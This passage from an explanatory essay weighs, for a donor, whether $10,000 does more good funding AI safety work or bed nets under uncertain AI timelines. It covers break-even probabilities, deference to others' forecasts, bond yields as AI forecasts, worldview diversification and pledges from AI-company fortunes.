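The donor can work out whether deferring would change her decision. In the earlier illustration, $1 billion of AI work saves 800,000 lives in expectation if transformative AI comes within ten years, so $1 million saves 800. Suppose that it saves nobody if AI comes later. The same $1 million spent on nets saves about 182 people, or roughly 200, either way. If p is the probability that transformative AI comes within ten years, AI work saves more lives when

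800 × p > 200

which means when p is above 25%. Suppose the donor meets someone whose judgment she respects as much as her own, and this person puts the chance at 10%.

| Probability she uses | Lives saved by $1 million of AI work | Lives saved by nets |
|---|---|---|
| Her own, 80% | 640 | 200 |
| The average of the two, 45% | 360 | 200 |
| The other person's, 10% | 80 | 200 |

She still prefers AI work if she moves halfway to the other person's forecast, but she buys nets if she defers completely. If she follows Lewis and counts her own view as one among many, the result depends on how many people she averages with. Three equals at 10% bring her down to 27.5%, which is still above the break-even point, but a fourth brings her down to 24%, which is below it, so she buys nets.

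The 25% break-even point depends heavily on how much AI work achieves. At $375 per life, the most favorable estimate so far, $1 million saves about 2,670 people. The break-even point is then 7.5%, so even a donor who deferred completely would choose AI work. At $2,500 per life, the break-even point is 50%, and the donor at 45% should buy nets. The 25% figure also assumes that AI work is useless if AI comes late, which is harsh. If the work still saved 100 people in that case, the break-even point would fall to about 14%.

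People who doubt her timeline may also doubt that the money would help, and it would be odd to defer to them on only one of these questions. Suppose they think $1 million of AI work would save only 100 people even if AI came soon. If she averages that separately with her own estimate of 800, she gets 450, and 45% of 450 is about 203. After deferring halfway on both questions, she has almost no reason to prefer one gift over the other.

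### Interest rates as a forecast

Most people can be wrong about AI without paying for it, but investors can't. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested treating interest rates as the market's forecast of transformative AI. In standard economic theory, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

r = ρ + σg

where g is the growth that people expect in their consumption, σ measures how much they want to keep consumption even over time, and ρ is how heavily they discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. People who expect AI to make them rich have less reason to save. So do people who expect it to kill them. Either way, borrowers have to offer higher interest to persuade anyone to lend. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

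At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6%. A fuller version of the model, which allows for uncertainty about dates, implied that a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would raise that rate by 6.5 percentage points, and a 50% chance within five years would raise it by 13. Whether the AI turned out safe or deadly made little difference to the predicted rise. Real rates in the data had never gone above 5%, so investors weren't expecting transformative AI that soon.

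Chow and colleagues concluded that either short timelines are wrong or the market is, in which case there was easily $1 trillion to be made from American government bonds alone. Anyone sure of a short timeline could bet that rates would rise, or borrow cheaply and give the money away. Someone who sees a 50% chance that everybody will be dead in a year, and who can borrow $10 without interest, expects to pay back only $5. Chow and colleagues developed the argument further in an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

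The first objection was that traders weren't thinking about the question. A commenter on the original post wrote that market prices "aren't mystical" and reflect only what traders have thought about, and doubted that trading firms had estimated the probability of transformative AI. Others replied that with so much money at stake, somebody would have looked into it. But a trader who had looked into it might not be able to bet on the conclusion. Another commenter explained that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off, so a convinced employee would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

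Readers also argued about whether the market had been slow to react to Covid. American shares started to fall on 20 February 2020, more than three weeks after a post on the EA Forum had warned about the virus. One commenter's household was discussing what to stock up on by 6 February. But another commenter had taken part that January in a forecasting tournament among rationalists, a community that overlaps with effective altruism, where only one participant thought Covid would probably kill 10,000 people. Shares began to fall just as several countries outside China were reporting their first large clusters of cases. A few people beat the market, but only by weeks, which is weak evidence that the market is wrong about AI by decades.

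According to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026), the 30-year real rate nearly doubled between the end of 2022 and mid-July 2026, when it reached 3.05%. By a rule of thumb in the original post, that rise would cut the price of a fund of very long bonds by about 29%, so a bet against such bonds would have earned a good return before costs. But AI may have had little to do with the rise. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) connects recent jumps to American tariffs and the war with Iran. The rate is also still far below the roughly 9% that the model implies for someone with a ten-year timeline.

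A bigger problem, raised by newer research, is that AI might push interest rates down. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led Metaculus forecasters to expect general AI sooner. On the standard theory, this would mean better AI made investors expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of extinction or unlimited abundance.

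Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations. The gains from AI may go mostly to rich households, which save more of their income and want safe bonds. AI could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found a similar fall around the release of proprietary models but signs of the opposite for open ones, which anyone can download.

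Economic theory doesn't settle whether expecting transformative AI should raise or lower interest rates either. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If growth brings new products that people badly want, such as treatments for aging, they might save more to afford them. The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models that give opposite answers. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to own as much as possible before AI arrives, and interest rates climb to 10–16%. In his later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero.

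If yields move when a new model comes out, investors are probably thinking about AI. But if good news about AI lowers yields, a low interest rate doesn't show that investors expect AI to come late. So the donor can't use the bond market to decide between her 80% and other people's 10%, and she would be unwise to borrow money on the theory that the market is wrong.

### Believers in a date

People with short timelines are often told they sound like a doomsday sect, and economists have studied how members of one such sect valued future money. Followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping expected the end of the world to begin on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, offered members of the group a choice between money paid before it and money paid after it. Almost all of them preferred $5 at once to any later sum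 on offer, up to $500. Apart from ordinary impatience, that makes sense only for someone at least 99% sure that the later money will be worthless. A comparison group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but don't set a date, were mostly willing to wait for a little more money.

Camping's followers made real sacrifices for their belief and were wrong. So when Jeff Kaufman gives away 81% of his family's income, or a researcher leaves a good career to work on AI safety, the donor learns that they are sincere but learns very little about when AI will arrive.

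The comparison fails in most other ways. Camping's followers were nearly certain of a single day a few weeks off, while someone with a short timeline spreads probability over many years. A person with a median of five years, who thinks money will be useless after the transition, should want about twice as much money to wait five years, or $10 in place of $5 today. Camping's followers refused a hundred times the $5 to wait four weeks. Many people with short timelines also expect money to be more useful during the transition, as MacAskill does, so saving doesn't show that they doubt their forecasts.

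The evidence also differs. Camping worked out his date from the Bible, and outsiders couldn't test it until the day came. When it passed, he said that an invisible judgment had taken place and that the world would end in October. AI forecasters also move their dates, but they have moved them both earlier and later, usually in response to measurements that other people can check, and before the old date has passed. Although Camping's failed prophecy is a good reason to distrust confidence as evidence, it does little to justify dismissing a forecast about AI.

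### Acting without being sure

A donor doesn't need other people to agree before she acts. *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, a 2022 post by a policy researcher at OpenAI, points out that governments regularly make policy without a consensus among experts. Most sensible steps on AI, such as improving risk assessment and getting competent people into government, are worth taking whether AGI is near or fairly far off. The researcher and some colleagues had correctly expected large improvements in AI-generated text and images between 2020 and 2022, but found that this foresight didn't help them prepare very much.

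Private finances depend much more on the date. Even at 80%, the donor has a one-in-five chance of reaching 2036 in a fairly normal world, where she will still need a pension. If she takes the average of 45%, a normal world is more likely than not. Kaufman can afford to stop paying into his retirement accounts because they already hold a lot of money. Someone without savings who copied him could be poor in old age, and someone who borrowed to give would still owe the money. The donor can reasonably risk $10,000 on a forecast because losing it wouldn't ruin her life.

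She should also prefer steps she can reverse. Lewis suggests that it may be better to wait a while before making a large and irreversible decision, such as a change of career, even after the probabilities first seem to favor it. A donor could volunteer or take a few months' leave before quitting her job. She can't get a donation back, but she can change her mind more easily if she decides each year where to give than if she pledges ten years of income to one cause.

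She should write her predictions down and keep two numbers: the probability she reaches from her own reasoning (here 80%) and the one she reaches after allowing for other people's views (here 45%). If she tells friends only the second, they may average it with their own estimates and count the same skeptics twice. Lewis recommends publishing the first number and acting on the second.

She would learn slowly if she only waited to see whether transformative AI arrives. Suppose she starts by trusting the 80% and the 10% forecasts equally, and that the yearly chance under each forecast stays constant. Three years without transformative AI would have a probability of 62% if her own forecast is right and 97% if the other one is, so her combined probability for the next ten years would fall only from 45% to 37%. It would take nearly nine such years to bring her below 25%, where nets become the better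 buy. So she needs predictions she can check sooner, such as whether an AI company can replace its whole research staff by the end of 2027.

She could also test her argument on someone who knows more. Lewis passes on a suggestion that two people who disagree choose an expert to read the unusual argument for a fee. The skeptic pays if the expert moves significantly toward the argument, and the believer pays if not.

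## Dividing money between the two bets

After moving her estimate halfway toward other people's, the donor puts the chance of transformative AI within ten years at 45%, so she may want to hedge. If she gives $5,000 to AI work and $5,000 to nets, some of her money will do good whether AI comes early or late. But if her only goal is to save as many lives as possible in expectation, hedging is a mistake.

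The table uses the same illustration as before. Spending $10,000 on AI work saves eight lives in expectation if transformative AI comes within ten years and none if it comes later, while spending it on nets saves about two either way.

| Budget | AI within ten years | AI later | Expected lives at 45% | Expected lives at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI work | 8 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Half each | 5 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
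| All nets | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The middle row is always halfway between the other two, so it can't come first. If the donor gives a share s of her money to AI work, and p is the probability that AI comes within ten years, the number of lives she saves in expectation is

2 + s × (8p − 2)

She should move all her money to AI work if p is above the 25% break-even, because every dollar she moves adds to the total, and none if p is below it. At exactly 25%, all splits are equally good, so she may divide the money but has no reason to.

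Uncertainty about timelines isn't enough to justify a split. Her 45% for p is already an average of two very different forecasts, and at 45% she still saves the most lives with AI work. But the formula assumes that her last dollar does as much good as her first, and that only the expected number of lives saved matters. A donor who rejects either assumption may have a good reason to divide her money.

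### When extra money does less

A funder with $1 billion can't expect its last dollar to do as much good as its first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world spends $500 million a year on AI work and that every doubling of that sum lowers the risk by the same amount. If the chance of early AI is 45%, the funder's first $1 million saves 360 lives in expectation when spent on AI work and 200 when spent on nets. Once total spending on AI work reaches $900 million, another $1 million there also saves only 200. The funder should therefore give $400 million to AI work and $600 million to nets, assuming the price of nets doesn't rise. It should give everything to AI work if the chance of early AI is 80%, and everything to nets if the chance is 10%.

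The donor's $10,000 would raise the world's spending from $500 million to $500.01 million and lower the value of the next dollar by about 0.002%, which is small enough for her to ignore. Diminishing returns matter to her only if she funds a very small need, such as the $4,000 a student needs to attend a research program, beyond which the student has no use for more money.

### Fear of failure and regret

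Some donors would hate to find out that their money had achieved nothing. For a small donor, this is a reason to give everything to nets rather than split the money. If she moves half her donation, $5,000, from nets to AI work, her chance of saving nobody rises from about one in six to about two in five. The AI gift barely offsets this rise, because in the illustration it has only about one chance in two billion of preventing extinction.

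She could still split her money by setting a minimum, such as an even chance of saving at least one person. She would need to spend about $3,800 on nets for that, leaving $6,200 for AI work. The plan is consistent, but it makes sense only if she cares about having saved somebody herself. If she cares only about how many children die, she can leave nets to the many other donors who buy them.

She might instead want to limit how far her choice can fall short of the best one. She saves six fewer lives than she could have if she buys only nets and AI comes early, and two fewer if she funds only AI work and AI comes late. Under a rule called minimax regret, she would make the larger of these possible losses as small as she can. She would then give $7,500 to AI work and $2,500 to nets, and save 1.5 fewer lives than the best choice would, whether AI comes early or late.

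This rule ignores probabilities, so it recommends the same split whether the chance of early AI is 1% or 99%. If that chance is 10%, she would save only 1.1 lives in expectation, when nets alone would save two. The rule might suit someone who has no idea what probability to use, but this donor has worked hard to estimate one.

Regret can also affect whether a donor keeps giving. Someone who would give up on charity after one big disappointment may do more good over a lifetime by splitting each gift between the two bets.

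### Worldview diversification

Large funders also split their money because they are unsure about values. Karnofsky set out the best-known version of this approach in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), written for the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs, whether about facts, morality or how to handle uncertainty, that favors a certain kind of giving. Worldview diversification means putting significant, though not necessarily equal, amounts of money behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible.

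He started with the case against it. At the time, GiveWell estimated that nets saved a year of human life for about $100, and Karnofsky's foundation estimated that campaigns against cages spared more than 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, the campaigns produce the equivalent of a year of hen life for one cent. That makes them 10,000 times as good as nets for someone who values hens and humans equally, and worthless for someone who thinks chickens don't matter. It would be a strange coincidence if the true value of a hen's life relative to a human's made the two about equally good.

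A funder who treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about timelines will not split the money. Even a 1% chance that hens count equally makes the campaigns 100 times as good as nets in expectation, so the campaigns get everything. By the same reasoning, a donor who is 99% sure that unborn people don't count would still have to fund AI work if ten billion future lives per dollar are at stake.

To justify a split, the funder has to deny that all these values fit on one scale. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, mainly argues that people with the same evidence can disagree about what kind of thing matters, and that there may be no neutral way to settle who is right. The funder therefore divides its money mostly according to how credible it finds each worldview. A donor dividing $10,000 this way, with 60% confidence in a view that favors nets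 and 40% in one that favors AI work, would give $6,000 to nets and $4,000 to AI work. Coefficient Giving admits that the philosophical premise is controversial.

Karnofsky's two other arguments both depend on diminishing returns. He guessed that once a cause such as farm animal welfare or AI risk received tens of millions of dollars a year from the foundation, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten causes and one is five times as good as each of the others. If a normal grant to one of the other nine does one unit of good, ten grants spread over all the causes do 5 + 9 = 14 units. Putting all the money into the best cause does 2 × 5 = 10. An even spread does less good only if the best cause is more than nine times as good as the others, and even then an uneven spread might do more good than funding the best cause alone.

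The other argument is based on a hypothetical bargain in which ten people with different values must agree on how to use a fortune before they know which of them will receive it. On Karnofsky's numbers, the winner can do two units of good for one cause or one unit for each of the ten. Sharing guarantees each person one unit, while not sharing gives each a one-in-ten chance of two units, or 0.2 in expectation, so they should all agree to share. Karnofsky thought a funder with outsized resources should act as though it had made this agreement. If returns were constant, the winner could do ten units of good for one cause. Each person would then expect one unit either way, and the bargain would appeal only to people who dislike the gamble.

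### Good left undone

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) objected that a funder that gives each cause a fixed amount every year does less good, by its own standards, than it could.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $1 million this year would save 100 lives through health programs or lower the risk of extinction by three in ten million through AI work. Next year, health has better projects and AI work has worse ones, so $1 million would save 200 lives or lower the risk by two in ten million. A funder with a fixed budget for each cause could move $1 million from health to AI work this year, then move $1 million from AI work to health next year. Over the two years, it would save 100 more lives and lower the risk by an extra one in ten million.

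Appealing to incomparable values doesn't answer this objection, because the funder only has to notice that one cause has a good year when the other has a bad one, which doesn't require deciding how many lives a given cut in risk is worth. A better defense is that funders often can't foresee these good and bad years. Sempere acknowledges that people can estimate the value of health projects fairly well, but that estimates for speculative work on the long-term future are very rudimentary. He suggests allowing trades between the budgets or, better, working out how much the funder values progress on each cause and moving money until the last dollar spent on each does equal good.

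Coefficient Giving tries to compare different kinds of grants within global health, and even there it is hard. According to its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), its researchers and GiveWell's each evaluated a sample of the other's grants. They agreed closely about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving rated its own, many of them for policy and research, about three times as highly as GiveWell did. It now converts between the two sets of estimates with what it calls a "fudge factor" of 1.6. An exchange rate between bed nets and AI safety would be much rougher, since two careful groups can differ threefold even about grants that mostly help people alive today.

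Still, Sempere is right to object to rigid budgets, because even a funder who can't compare causes precisely can move money when one of them has an unusually good opportunity.

### Why the donor's case is different

Karnofsky wrote that worldview diversification doesn't make sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for someone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. Coefficient Giving likewise thinks smaller donors can sensibly focus on one area.

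A large funder gets practical benefits from working on several causes. Its staff learn about each field, so it can move money quickly if it changes its mind. It can advise donors with different values. It also learns from fields where results come fast, while a funder that made only long-shot bets might not know for decades whether its judgment was good. The donor with $10,000 has no staff to train, and she can change causes next year by giving elsewhere.

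Her gift is also a tiny part of what the world gives. Other people already fund both nets and AI safety, so she doesn't have to balance the two herself. If she thinks AI work gets too small a share of the total, she can do the most to correct that by giving it all her money, and the same goes for nets. If she feels two separate duties, such as helping the poorest people now and protecting future generations, she has a good reason to give to both, but that reason has little to do with when AI will arrive.

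### What people who expect AI soon are doing

Coefficient Giving is the clearest example of a funder making both bets. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, including $157 million for technical AI safety, up from $46 million a year earlier. It also funds other AI work, including policy. It first planned to give a little over 10% of its 2026 funding to GiveWell's recommendations. After July's increase, that share would be around 40% if its other plans stayed the same.

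Berger spent most of his career there on global health and was at first skeptical of the AI work. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow down, but it didn't. He wrote in March that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. A leader who thought AI was about to make health charity worthless would hardly approve more than five times as much money for it. But the increase is compatible with the outweighing view, because AI safety can't absorb unlimited money. Berger warned that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026, partly because the funder has too few people to find and evaluate new projects.

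Its leaders disagree about why it funds both. Berger thought GiveWell's safer, better-tested grants had extra value as a small amount of worldview diversification. Otis Reid, who leads the health work, thought an ordinary cost-benefit comparison was already enough to justify them.

80,000 Hours, a careers organization, made a more concentrated bet. In 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the transition to AGI go well, although it had long advised on many other problems too. An organization can specialize like this without believing that the other problems no longer matter, especially if other groups still work on them.

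In October 2025, MacAskill proposed a "third way" for effective altruism, as an alternative to letting the movement fade or returning it to its classic causes. He wanted it to take on neglected problems such as AI-enabled coups, the moral status of digital minds and the governance of space, while continuing its work on global health, farm animals, AI safety and biosecurity. He suggested that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on the newer problems for now, rising to 30% or more, and that perhaps half of its online debate should be about the AI transition.

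These are shares of a whole movement's people and attention, so a single donor can't use them to decide how to divide $10,000. A movement has diminishing returns for the same reason a large funder does. MacAskill noted that AI safety researchers can now start on about $1 million a year, including equity, while hardly anybody is training to work on the newer problems. He also said he was not telling everyone to focus entirely on preparing for advanced AI. He saw a reasonable chance that AI would not surpass humans within ten years, and planned to reconsider his own focus after five.

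### Promises and payments from AI fortunes

The largest sums now come from the AI companies, but most of the money has only been pledged. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the initial share price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, adds that about half of the staff take part in the company's donation matching, which was three to one for some early employees.

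Anthropic also plans its own fund. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, worth about $75 billion at the November valuation, if stockholders approve. It names no recipients, but mentions large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups and help for workers harmed by AI. IHP's *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026) cites Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as saying that global health is becoming a focus for the company, and predicts that the founders' personal giving will go in a similar direction.

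The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has even more on paper. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that year it gave away about $41 million, or 0.02% of the stake. Its giving has since sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and has paid several hundred million of that.

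| Giver | Promised | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the initial share price | Mostly still to come |
| Anthropic's fund | About $75 billion in shares | Still a plan in November 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, pledged in October 2025 | $41 million in 2025, several hundred million since about April 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 and $3.5 billion for 2027–2028 | More than $8 billion to all causes since 2014 |

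The OpenAI Foundation's first $25 billion is for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, on the theory that better models will need more data to find new treatments. Funding datasets is a slow kind of health charity that becomes more valuable if powerful AI comes soon. The foundation also funds work that has much less to do with AI timelines. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 American nonprofits, including arts groups and local news organizations, that will share $50 million.

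A donor can't learn much about these people's timelines from their pledges. Founders who expect AI to transform the world soon might delay their giving because they agree with MacAskill that money will do more good during the transition. They might also delay because they can't sell their shares yet, or because giving away billions of dollars well is hard. *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that some critics suspect AI companies make such promises to win goodwill from a public that fears for its safety and its jobs.

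Money that has already reached charities is better evidence of what a funder values, though it doesn't show when AI will arrive. The new AI fortunes may provide more such evidence from next spring, when many Anthropic employees can give away most of their shares for the first time.
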